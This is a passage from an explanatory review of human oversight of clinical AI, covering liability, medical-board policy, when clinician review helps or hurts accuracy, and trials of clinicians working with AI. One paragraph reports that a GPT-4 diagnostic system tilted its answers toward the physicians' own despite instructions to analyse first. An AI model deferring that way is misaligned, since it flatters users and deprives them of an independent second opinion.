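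A nurse reviewing one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the problem, because even if the score looked low, some patients do need less help than they seem to.

Abdelqader and colleagues also report that pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure oxygen in the blood, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Suppose a hospital's early-warning program relies on these readings and misses 10% of deteriorating White patients and 30% of deteriorating Black patients. Suppose also that each of 20 doctors treats 50 deteriorating patients a year, 45 White and 5 Black.

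| Who is looking | White patients deteriorating | Missed | Black patients deteriorating | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, over a year | 45 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| The hospital, over a year | 900 | 90 | 100 | 30 |

Most of the misses a doctor sees involve White patients, so she has no obvious reason to suspect a problem with race. Even if the program missed only 10% of Black patients, a doctor with five of them would see at least one miss in about four years out of ten, so she can learn almost nothing from one or two. The hospital would expect about 10 misses among its 100 Black patients if the program worked equally well for everyone, and 30 is far too many to be due to chance.

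Reviewing each case more carefully would not help much either, because a doctor who checks a reassuring score will probably look at the oxygen reading, which is wrong for the same reason as the score.

The hospital can find the pattern only if it records patients' race, learns which of them deteriorated and compares the groups. Even then, it may miss what Abulibdeh and colleagues call intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to several groups at once. If the program failed mainly on Black women over 80, and the hospital treated four of them a year, several hospitals would have to pool their records to detect the problem.

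### Too many alarms and too little time

The *Lancet* article also argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints prevent clinicians from questioning AI properly, so their review becomes a quick approval. In an example from Abdelqader and colleagues, an algorithm pages a nurse at two in the morning about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient has no fever and looks well, and the algorithm has already raised several alerts that shift. Someone has to decide within seconds whether to believe the new one.

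Researchers at a large academic hospital tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic records. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Among 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, it would raise alerts for 180, and about 23 of those would have sepsis. A clinician who dismissed every alert without looking would be right about seven times out of eight, so clinicians may get into the habit of doing so.

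The other 47 patients with sepsis trigger no alert, so requiring a clinician to review every alert does not help them.

The problem is worse where there are few clinicians. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that many clinicians in low- and middle-income countries have very large numbers of patients, little time and few diagnostic resources. They think oversight that depends on a human always being available is unrealistic there and may even add to the risk. More time would help, but perhaps not enough. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes experiments in which doctors missed many AI errors even after training.

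### Who answers to the medical board

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the association of the boards that license and discipline American doctors, has made the strongest official statement that the doctor is responsible. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm.

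Under the policy, the endocrinologist should be able to give a reason if she follows the AI. Without one, she may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from the AI's advice, she should document why and be prepared to defend the decision. She is also expected to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output, even if the algorithm is too complex for anyone to understand.

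The Federation also asks hospitals to give doctors reports on how AI tools perform and to review the tools regularly. But its member boards have power over doctors, not software. In BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a Federation lawyer, giving personal views, told a conference that each state's statute determines whether a board's authority covers an AI tool. In Utah, for example, the medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription renewals, and the state declined.

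The 2024 policy is guidance that does not bind the boards, and the Federation is reconsidering it. In May 2026 it set up a group to review the rules, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation*, 2026). In November it published a joint report with the AMA, which found that licensing rules and malpractice law were not designed for AI. A draft is due for public comment in December and a vote in April 2027, according to a Taiwanese news article (葉, *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制*, 2026), and the 2024 policy stands until that vote. By December the Federation was calling for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that themselves diagnose or renew prescriptions (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026).

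### Who pays for the harm

A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to go to court. US malpractice law requires the patient to prove that the doctor provided worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence. It may also share liability if it deployed an unsafe tool or failed to train its staff, as *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains.

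A patient who sues the developer would do so under product liability law, and must generally show that the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings. American courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. For drugs and medical devices, many also accept that a manufacturer has done its duty if it adequately warned the doctor, who is then supposed to protect the patient. A developer that tells doctors to verify every output could try to use the same defence. Abdelqader and colleagues add that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. Such terms cannot normally stop an injured patient from suing the vendor, but they can leave the hospital to pay the compensation.

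The European Union is making it easier for patients to claim compensation from developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume that the software was defective. A doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. Each country still sets its own malpractice law, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposal to harmonise rules on fault in cases involving AI.

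However, a wrong answer alone does not prove that software is defective. A program that reads mammograms with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten when it is working as intended. If a radiologist also misses a cancer that a competent colleague might well have missed, the patient may have no successful claim against either the company or the doctor.

In the thyroid example, the law adds to the pressure on the endocrinologist. If she overrides a correct warning, any claim will be against her or her hospital, because the software was not defective.

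### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology's reputation.

Clinicians may be held responsible for decisions made with AI tools they have little control over. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, they did not ask for most of the tools they use, are rarely consulted about buying them, and seldom see the data from their testing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 13 papers that left responsibility with the clinician and two others that reported influence over decisions moving to vendors, developers and workflow designers. A doctor interviewed for *Evaluating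 accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study, signs the treatment orders but wondered how far developers should answer for bad advice from their software.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to the law and warn that clinicians could unfairly be held liable for errors they have limited control over. This is still mainly a prediction, because courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. But safety could suffer before courts rule, because a company that expects doctors to take the blame has less reason to spend money on preventing errors, and the doctors cannot change its software.

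### Institutions fail too

One reply to these critics is that hospitals and developers have not earned the trust that would shift to them from clinicians. Health systems chose the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, and hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model.

Interviews reported in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that such failures are systemic. The researchers found that institutions generally have little incentive to build systems that would reveal harm from their own AI. Responsibility for monitoring is spread so widely that errors are hard to trace. One legal scholar told them that even showing that an AI system had caused a particular harm would be hard, because patients are already ill when they arrive. Price also notes that testing AI locally takes expertise, infrastructure and staff, which a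 small rural hospital may not be able to spare.

The critics' remedy therefore depends on institutions doing work that many of them now avoid. If a health system stopped relying on clinicians before that changed, patients could lose a weak safeguard, such as an endocrinologist using her own judgement to stop a needless biopsy, and get nothing in return.

Patients may also need a particular person to question. In focus groups reported in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants expected their clinicians to protect them from AI's mistakes. "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool," one of them said. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* found in the literature that when developers, hospitals, regulators and clinicians share responsibility, it becomes hard to identify who should answer for an error. A patient with a delayed diagnosis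 could spend months being passed between the hospital and the vendor. Parsons and Rodman similarly argue that someone must own the decision.

But the person who explains a decision does not have to be the one who compensates the patient for harm. A doctor could tell the patient what happened and why, while the hospital investigates and the developer or an insurer pays. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a similar framework that sets out who monitors the system, who investigates incidents and how patients can obtain an explanation and redress. Many of these duties are not yet law, so a hospital that wants patients to have a named contact will have to appoint one itself.

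### What the clinician would still do

Few of these critics want to remove clinicians. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to treating them as a failsafe. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be "one voice in clinical deliberation", which implies that clinicians would still take part. They would also give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and make the organisations that design and deploy those systems liable.

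But deliberation takes longer than clicking "approve", and the *Lancet* paper argues that clinicians lack time. Its proposal can work only if hospitals provide more staff or reserve deliberation for decisions that need it, such as choices about chemotherapy. A routine overnight sepsis alert probably would not qualify.

Baydili and colleagues suggest a more practical division of responsibility. Developers should define what the software is for, document its limits and test every update. Hospitals should choose it, test it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents. The clinician remains responsible for interpreting the output in light of the patient's circumstances, and needs the time and authority to reject it. They argue that she should not be solely responsible when she cannot inspect the training data, control the updates or detect a decline in the software's performance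 by herself. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends much the same division and adds that hospitals should record disagreements between clinicians and AI for later review.

The endocrinologist would then still examine the thyroid, discuss the biopsy with her patient and answer for a careless reading of the scan. Her decision to override the AI would also go into a record that the hospital could use to find out how often the program mistakes cysts for cancer. If that happened too often, the hospital and the developer would have to fix the program or switch it off.

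## Do clinicians and AI together do better than either alone?

An endocrinologist who overrides an AI's warning may be correcting an error or introducing one. If clinicians correct more errors than they introduce, the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone. If they also do better than the clinician alone, this is called complementarity. Wachter expects physicians aided by AI to achieve it, while Emanuel and his co-authors do not expect it to last.

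Friedman's theorem concerns only a weaker result, that clinicians do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this "human augmentation" and use "synergy" for complementarity. Augmentation is easy when the AI performs better than the clinician. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can then improve by always following the AI's advice, so the only reasons to involve them are legal or ethical. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI can therefore show that the AI helps them, but not that they improve on the AI alone.

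### Why a better machine is harder to improve on

Emanuel's point that a doctor's review can make a very accurate AI worse can be put as a formula. Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability *a*. When it is right, the clinician keeps its answer with probability *r*. When it is wrong, she replaces its answer with the correct one with probability *w*. The pair ends up with the right answer if the machine was right and she left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and she corrected it:

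Accuracy of the pair = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

Compared with the machine alone, her review gains (1 − *a*)*w* in corrected errors and loses *a*(1 − *r*) in spoiled answers. The pair beats the machine only if

(1 − *a*)*w* > *a*(1 − *r*)

If a clinician keeps 95% of a machine's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, whether she improves on the machine depends on how accurate it is. In 1,000 cases, a machine with 80% accuracy gets 800 right. She keeps 760 of those and corrects 80 of the 200 errors, so together they get 840 right, 40 more than the machine alone. If the machine's accuracy rises to 90%, she keeps 855 of its 900 right answers and corrects 40 of its 100 errors, for a total of 895, 5 fewer than the machine alone. She reviews as well as before, but she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. She improves on the machine only when its accuracy is below about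 89%.

As a machine becomes more accurate, a clinician's margin for mistakes shrinks quickly. If she corrects 40% of the machine's errors, she can wrongly overrule up to 10% of its right answers before doing net harm when the machine is 80% accurate. The limit falls to about 4% at 90% accuracy and to 0.4%, or one right answer in 250, at 99% accuracy.

If she keeps overruling one in twenty of the machine's right answers, the two of them cannot be right more than 95% of the time, however accurate the machine becomes. A simulation of nurses' decisions, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, found a similar limit. Experienced nurses with simple cases deferred to the AI least. If their own accuracy was 70% or lower, no AI, however good, could bring the team's error rate below 10%.

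Developers determine *a*, but training and design can change *r* and *w*. Telling clinicians to override more often would mostly replace automation bias with automation neglect, raising *w* but lowering *r*. A clinician who accepts every answer does only as well as the machine, and one who ignores it does only as well as she would alone. For the two to do better together than either alone, she has to override more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right. She can do that if she knows something about the patient that the machine does not, or if she can tell which of its answers are less reliable.

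The example may even overstate how much the clinician contributes, because it assumes that she keeps correcting 40% of errors as the machine improves. Developers may well fix the obvious errors first, and the remaining errors could be the hardest for clinicians to spot.

### What the research adds up to

Vaccaro and colleagues, whose meta-analysis Emanuel and his co-authors rely on, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare studies that used different scales, they expressed differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone.

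The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. For example, in two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they made the AI's results worse. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair achieved complementarity, doing better than either alone.

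The formula gives some idea of how people used the advice. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to get from 73% to 90% on the birds, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they must have overruled at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that holds in medicine, clinicians will stop being able to improve on AI in the same tasks in which it overtakes them.

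The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner when they chose between fixed options, and somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as supporters of dividing the work would recommend. Their results were promising, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

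These experiments involved online workers and students as well as doctors, and their results varied enormously, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and attributes the meta-analysis's pessimistic conclusion to the design of the experiments, most of which gave people little opportunity to learn. Someone who never finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong cannot learn when to overrule it. A radiologist who uses the same program for two years might learn this if she finds out what happened to the patients.

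Research confined to health care suggests the same. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies in 2025. They found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at language models. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone. The AI improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates of roughly 26–36% undermined the gain.

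The widest survey of the field is *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of these, 121 reported positive findings. That sounds like overwhelming support, but a finding could count as positive if clinicians worked faster or simply accepted the system. The table shows where the evidence lies. (Some studies appear in more than one row.)

| Part of care | Studies | Positive | How researchers usually judged success |
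|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88 | 75 | Accuracy, sensitivity and reading time |
| Choice of treatment | 26 | 23 | Clinicians' opinions, time taken and changes to decisions |
| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 | Speed, priority given to urgent cases and use of resources |
| Records and administration | 11 | 9 | Staff opinions and fit with existing work |

Only 4 of the 26 treatment studies measured success by patient outcomes. In records and administration, only 3 of the 11 studies measured time saved objectively, and such measures can leave out the added work of reviewing AI drafts. Even in diagnosis, only 36 of the 67 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 could not show whether clinicians and AI did better together than either did alone.

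### The 227 radiologists

Rajpurkar's proposal draws on an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw a good AI program's predictions and whether they saw information about the patient that the AI did not have. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

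Ramesh and colleagues report that the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and that its stated probabilities were closer to the truth than those of 90% of them. Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, yet the experiment did not show even augmentation on average, let alone complementarity.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's opinion with their own. They gave its predictions too little weight, an error called automation neglect. They also treated the two opinions as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

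An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 1 in 10 patients like this one has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the scan, and its flag alone would also multiply the odds by four. If the two findings were independent, the odds would become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI flagged the scan because of the same shadow, its flag adds almost no new information. The probability is still close to 31%, and the radiologist would be counting the shadow twice if she estimated 64%.

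Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This argument for dividing the work by case depends on the mistakes being hard to correct, and the experiment did not show that they can't be corrected. AI help did reduce errors by 10 percentage points where the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

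Clinicians and AI can also gain from each other. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms on chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists were no better at detecting a partly collapsed lung, but they beat all eight algorithms in a group of cases that made up 29.6% of the sample. The study took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so the comparison may favour people who think like radiologists. A system that could identify in advance the cases where radiologists do better could rely on a radiologist for them.

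Using a rule to combine clinicians' and AI systems' opinions would avoid relying on the clinician to weigh the AI's advice correctly. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most accurate diagnoses, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adds that people can improve the result even if they are less accurate than the machine on average, provided their confidence matches how often they are right. The rule can then give their opinion more weight when they are more likely to be right. The diagnostic study used written cases, though, and a clinic would need time to collect several opinions on one patient.

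### Physicians with a language model

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues found that physicians who used a general-purpose language model to diagnose written cases did significantly worse than the model did alone. One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to prompt it. In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the researchers randomly gave some of 92 physicians access to GPT-4 while they decided how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only their usual resources. The model could therefore help physicians, but neither trial showed that physicians using the model did better than the model alone.

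Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how physicians and AI work together. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis and set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. A researcher showed the 70 physicians how to paste each case into the system, so prompting skill mattered less. Physicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they had the AI's answer from the start.

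The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract). The difference between the AI and the pairs could be chance, partly because the AI's score rests on only 30 answers, so the trial does not show that physicians made the AI worse. It suggests that better teamwork can close most of the gap without the pairs outperforming the AI. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small study of five cases, physicians with AI also beat physicians alone but only matched the AI.

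Everett's team also noticed that when physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, the AI's answers seemed to lean towards theirs, despite instructions to analyse the case first. An AI answer that copies the physician's is worth much less as a second opinion.

GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer models may explain their advice better, making it easier for physicians to judge. But they also leave physicians fewer errors to correct, so a better model would not necessarily make it easier for physician and model together to do better than either alone.

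*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a more recent system, Google's AMIE, using test results from 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists took part. For each patient, one cardiologist assessed the case with AMIE's help and another assessed it without. Specialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

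The cardiologists corrected some of AMIE's mistakes. It once described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the reports, and withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it. In another case, AMIE, which could not see the test dates, concluded that one of two measurements of heart function had to be wrong because they disagreed. The cardiologist found in the patient's chart that treatment between the two tests explained the change.

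Complementarity requires corrections like these, but nobody knows whether there were enough of them for the pairs to do better than AMIE alone. AMIE assessed all 107 cases by itself, but the trial did not compare those assessments with the pairs'. An earlier study of the same approach, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), came closer to making this comparison. Specialists compared AMIE with cardiologists, and then cardiologists who had seen AMIE's answers with cardiologists who had not. They did not compare AMIE with the cardiologists it had helped, which would have shown whether the cardiologists were adding anything. Many of the researchers in the later trial worked for Google.

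The clearest medical example of complementarity is a writing task. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians revised AI drafts of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals rated the medical validity of 85.4% of the revised drafts highly, compared with 64.6% of explanations by physicians alone and 53.3% of those by AI alone. This fits the finding that pairs do better at creating things than at choosing between options, and the pattern that people at least as good as the AI can improve on it. But the study took place at one hospital and used invented scenarios, and health professionals' high ratings do not show that a grieving family would understand the explanations.

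### In working clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model on real patients more thoroughly than almost anyone. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Its system, AI Consult, automatically checks the notes as the officer types them and raises an alert if something looks wrong.

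One officer, Njeri, told a reporter about an infant with a faint whoosh in his heartbeat. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed: "That child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

OpenAI and Penda's 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran the randomised trial that Ranji cites, and published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the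 main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial can rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Officers with the AI also kept better notes and spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents.

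Part of the explanation may be that officers did not act on much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' handling of the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. In the formula, *r* seems to have been low. No group received care from AI alone, so nobody can tell whether the officers' involvement helped or hindered.

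The trial may also have missed benefits that take longer than 14 days to appear. A child whose heart defect goes unnoticed at one visit might seem well two weeks later. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so the AI had less room to improve care than it might have in a poorly run clinic.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a much larger study of routine care, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist came to read nearly twice as many scans a month, and patients' death rate did not change.

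This may be because radiologists learned to trust a good tool, in which case *r* rose and patients gained, but they may also have stopped checking as carefully, in which case *w* fell. Telling the two apart would require an independent record of which patients had clots, because the rate of agreement looks the same either way. Later scans give only weak evidence. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, they and the AI agreed that there was no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

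### Why the results disagree

The table sets five of these studies side by side. The first three scores are better when higher and the last two when lower.

| Study and measure | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues: score on written diagnostic cases | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*: score on five cases | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
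| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts*: explanations rated highly | 64.6% | 53.3% | 85.4% |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues: assessments with significant errors | 24.3% | Not compared | 13.1% |
| Agweyu and colleagues: treatment failures, before adjustment | 2.0% | Not tested | 2.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the human-AI team is compared with. Li and colleagues write that a growing body of evidence shows people and AI together outperforming either alone, and they list the MASAI screening trial among their examples. But MASAI never tested AI alone, so although it is good evidence that AI helps clinicians (augmentation), it cannot show whether the team outperforms both clinicians and AI working alone (complementarity). For some tasks, a comparison with AI alone makes no sense. An analysis of 43 trials found that doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI find more polyps, according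 to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Software that marks polyps on a screen cannot do the colonoscopy itself, so the only useful comparison is with a doctor who has no AI.

The comparison also depends on what information each side has. In a written case, the physician and the AI have the same text, so the physician can add only better reasoning. Li and colleagues describe a dermatology study in which clinicians clearly beat a leading AI system because they also had the patient's history and other clues not in the image. Trials on written cases may therefore understate what clinicians contribute. But these trials also remove interruptions and the pressure of waiting patients, which could make clinicians look better than they would in ordinary practice. Penda's officers saw their patients and still often failed to act on good advice.

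Whether clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own has a smaller and less certain effect. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who had the AI's opinion from the start scored about the same overall as those who answered first, but 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. According to Qian, Liu's team also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when clinician or AI handed over to the other. Higher scores don't show that this order is the safest, because if the AI is better than the physician, any order that makes physicians follow it more closely will raise their scores, even if they are thinking less.

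Training seems to help, especially for beginners. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, studies that taught people about the tool, its explanations and its uncertainty reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the AI. Of 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. These mixed results make it less surprising that Vaccaro and colleagues found no average effect.

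### The trial that nobody has run

To settle the question for a particular kind of care, a trial would randomly assign patients to a clinician alone, AI alone or both together, and compare their health outcomes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that compare physicians against AI, physicians with and without AI, and AI alone against physicians using it. It also explains why researchers tend to avoid measuring health outcomes. Whether a patient dies matters far more than a doctor's score on a diagnosis, but it depends on many other things, while the score can be traced to the AI's advice fairly easily.

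Such a trial would have to be large. If 2% of patients had a treatment failure, as at Penda, researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each of the three groups, or 33,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. They would need more if they assigned clinicians rather than patients to the groups, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer, and the Penda researchers estimate that comparing even two groups on these outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients.

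The group treated by AI alone also raises an ethical problem, because it would be wrong to leave a patient with chest pain to an untested system. Researchers could begin with low-risk decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the prescription renewals in Utah, and give every patient a quick route to a clinician. They would also have to give the clinicians in the third group training and enough time to read the AI's advice. Otherwise, better results from AI alone would show only that the partnership was badly organised.

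Hospitals could estimate *a*, *r*, *w* and the clinicians' unaided accuracy without waiting for this trial. For a sample of cases, a clinician would record a first opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and the hospital would keep that opinion, the AI's answer, the final decision and what the patient turned out to have. The method works only where the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known, as it does with most cancers and fractures, and it measures how often decisions are correct, not how they affect patients' health. The hospital would also have to repeat it whenever the developer replaced the model, because an upgrade from 80% to 90% accuracy could make the clinicians' review slightly harmful instead of useful, even if the clinicians themselves hadn't changed.

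## Can clinicians catch AI errors, and will they keep the skill?

In the formula for how often a clinician and a machine are right together, *w* is the share of the machine's errors that the clinician corrects. To correct an error, she has to notice that something may be wrong, have grounds to doubt the machine more than herself, work out the right answer, and act on it, even if that means extra paperwork or an argument with a manager. If she succeeds at each of these four steps 80% of the time, she corrects only about 41% of the errors.

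To catch an AI error, a clinician needs attention to notice the problem, enough sense of how reliable the AI is to doubt its output, medical knowledge to work out the right answer, and time and authority to act on it. Weakness at any one of these steps can let most errors through, even if the clinician is excellent at the other three.

### Errors in notes and messages

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed the drafts were trustworthy. Because the experiment counted corrections, it doesn't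 show whether a physician missed an error or saw it and left it uncorrected.

Serious errors are probably rarer in practice than in that experiment, which makes it harder to stay alert to them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. About 1.5% contained something with no basis in the original data, and 44% of those inventions were significant, or about one in every 155 sentences. The AI also left things out, at a rate of 3.45%.

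Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. But checking can work well. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A transcript is easier to check than a proposed diagnosis because the reviewer can compare it with what people said, while a doctor has nothing similar to compare a diagnosis with.

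### Forty heart sounds

A randomised study tested whether doctors notice when an AI system that has been working well starts to fail (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026). The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

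The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its answers to control how often it was wrong. Its answers were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something had broken.

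Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before seeing any advice.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided participants |
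| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided participants |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal, so random guessing would have scored about 50% throughout. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so a participant who rejected all its answers would have scored 100%. The participants' score of 58.3% is therefore also the share of the AI's errors that they corrected, or *w*, and it shows that they trusted the AI too much in that block. They trusted it too little in the first block, where they must have overruled almost one in ten of its right answers.

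The recordings had not become harder, because among participants who answered first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not change significantly from block to block. In the last three blocks, these participants often changed a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

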